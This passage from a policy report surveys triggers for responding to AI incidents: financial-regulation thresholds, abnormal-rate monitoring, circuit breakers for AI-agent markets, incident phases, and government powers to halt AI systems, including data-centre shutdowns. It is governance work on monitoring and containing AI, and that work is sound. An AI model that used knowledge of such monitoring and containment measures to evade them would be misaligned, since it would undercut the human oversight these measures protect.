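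Gomez and colleagues point to a more detailed model in financial regulation, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. It uses several thresholds to identify major computer incidents at financial firms, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption for more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. The loss threshold is much lower than the $1 billion in California's AI law, but both laws' thresholds measure size rather than growth.

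For harms that are always present at some level, Gomez and colleagues recommend a trigger based on an abnormal change in their rate, severity or distribution. Banks already monitor fraud this way, responding when losses differ from a normal level by more than a set tolerance. Like the malaria alerts in Ethiopia, such a trigger requires a record of what is normal. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish one, and that AI companies hold most of the relevant data. They treat speed of spread as a measure of urgency that can't justify escalation by itself.

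*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) comes closer to a growth trigger by proposing automatic "circuit breakers" for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A rapid increase in transactions could trigger higher fees or limits on particular agents, and a more serious disturbance could pause all non-essential activity. Trading would fully resume once someone had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal gives no numerical thresholds. It would also work better in a market whose operator sees every transaction than against fraud, which most victims never report.

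Abraham and colleagues doubt that AI incident data are good enough for an automatic count trigger. They propose six phases, from no known incidents to rare incidents under effective control, and want experts to decide which phase applies. In the "rapid expansion" phase, incidents increase faster than use of the technology. This definition helps distinguish a more dangerous model from a more popular one, but a company deciding whether to suspend access still has to consider the total number of victims.

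The approach was tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and the distances their cars drive. For 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the average reporting delay was 170 days. A regulator can use data that late to follow a long-term trend, but not to time a suspension.

Some companies and governments have less precise plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA under which the company could reduce access to a model after detecting misuse, or withdraw it if "significant misuse risks emerge". The quoted policy doesn't define "significant". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes Chinese guidelines that set four levels of incident severity and recommend automated monitoring of user prompts and model responses.

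Governments may also need the means to stop an attack themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the example of shutting down a data centre that runs an AI system used in a large cyberattack. A shutdown could stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model in a known data centre, even though no AI company could suspend the attacker's access.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disagreement over a threshold, or over whether a crisis has crossed it, can prevent governments from acting together. They suggest preparing abilities that would be useful in many kinds of crisis. In a small pilot, they rated 13 such abilities against a range of imagined crises. The ability to contain a deployed AI system was needed less often than general coordination, but was rated decisive more often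 than any other.
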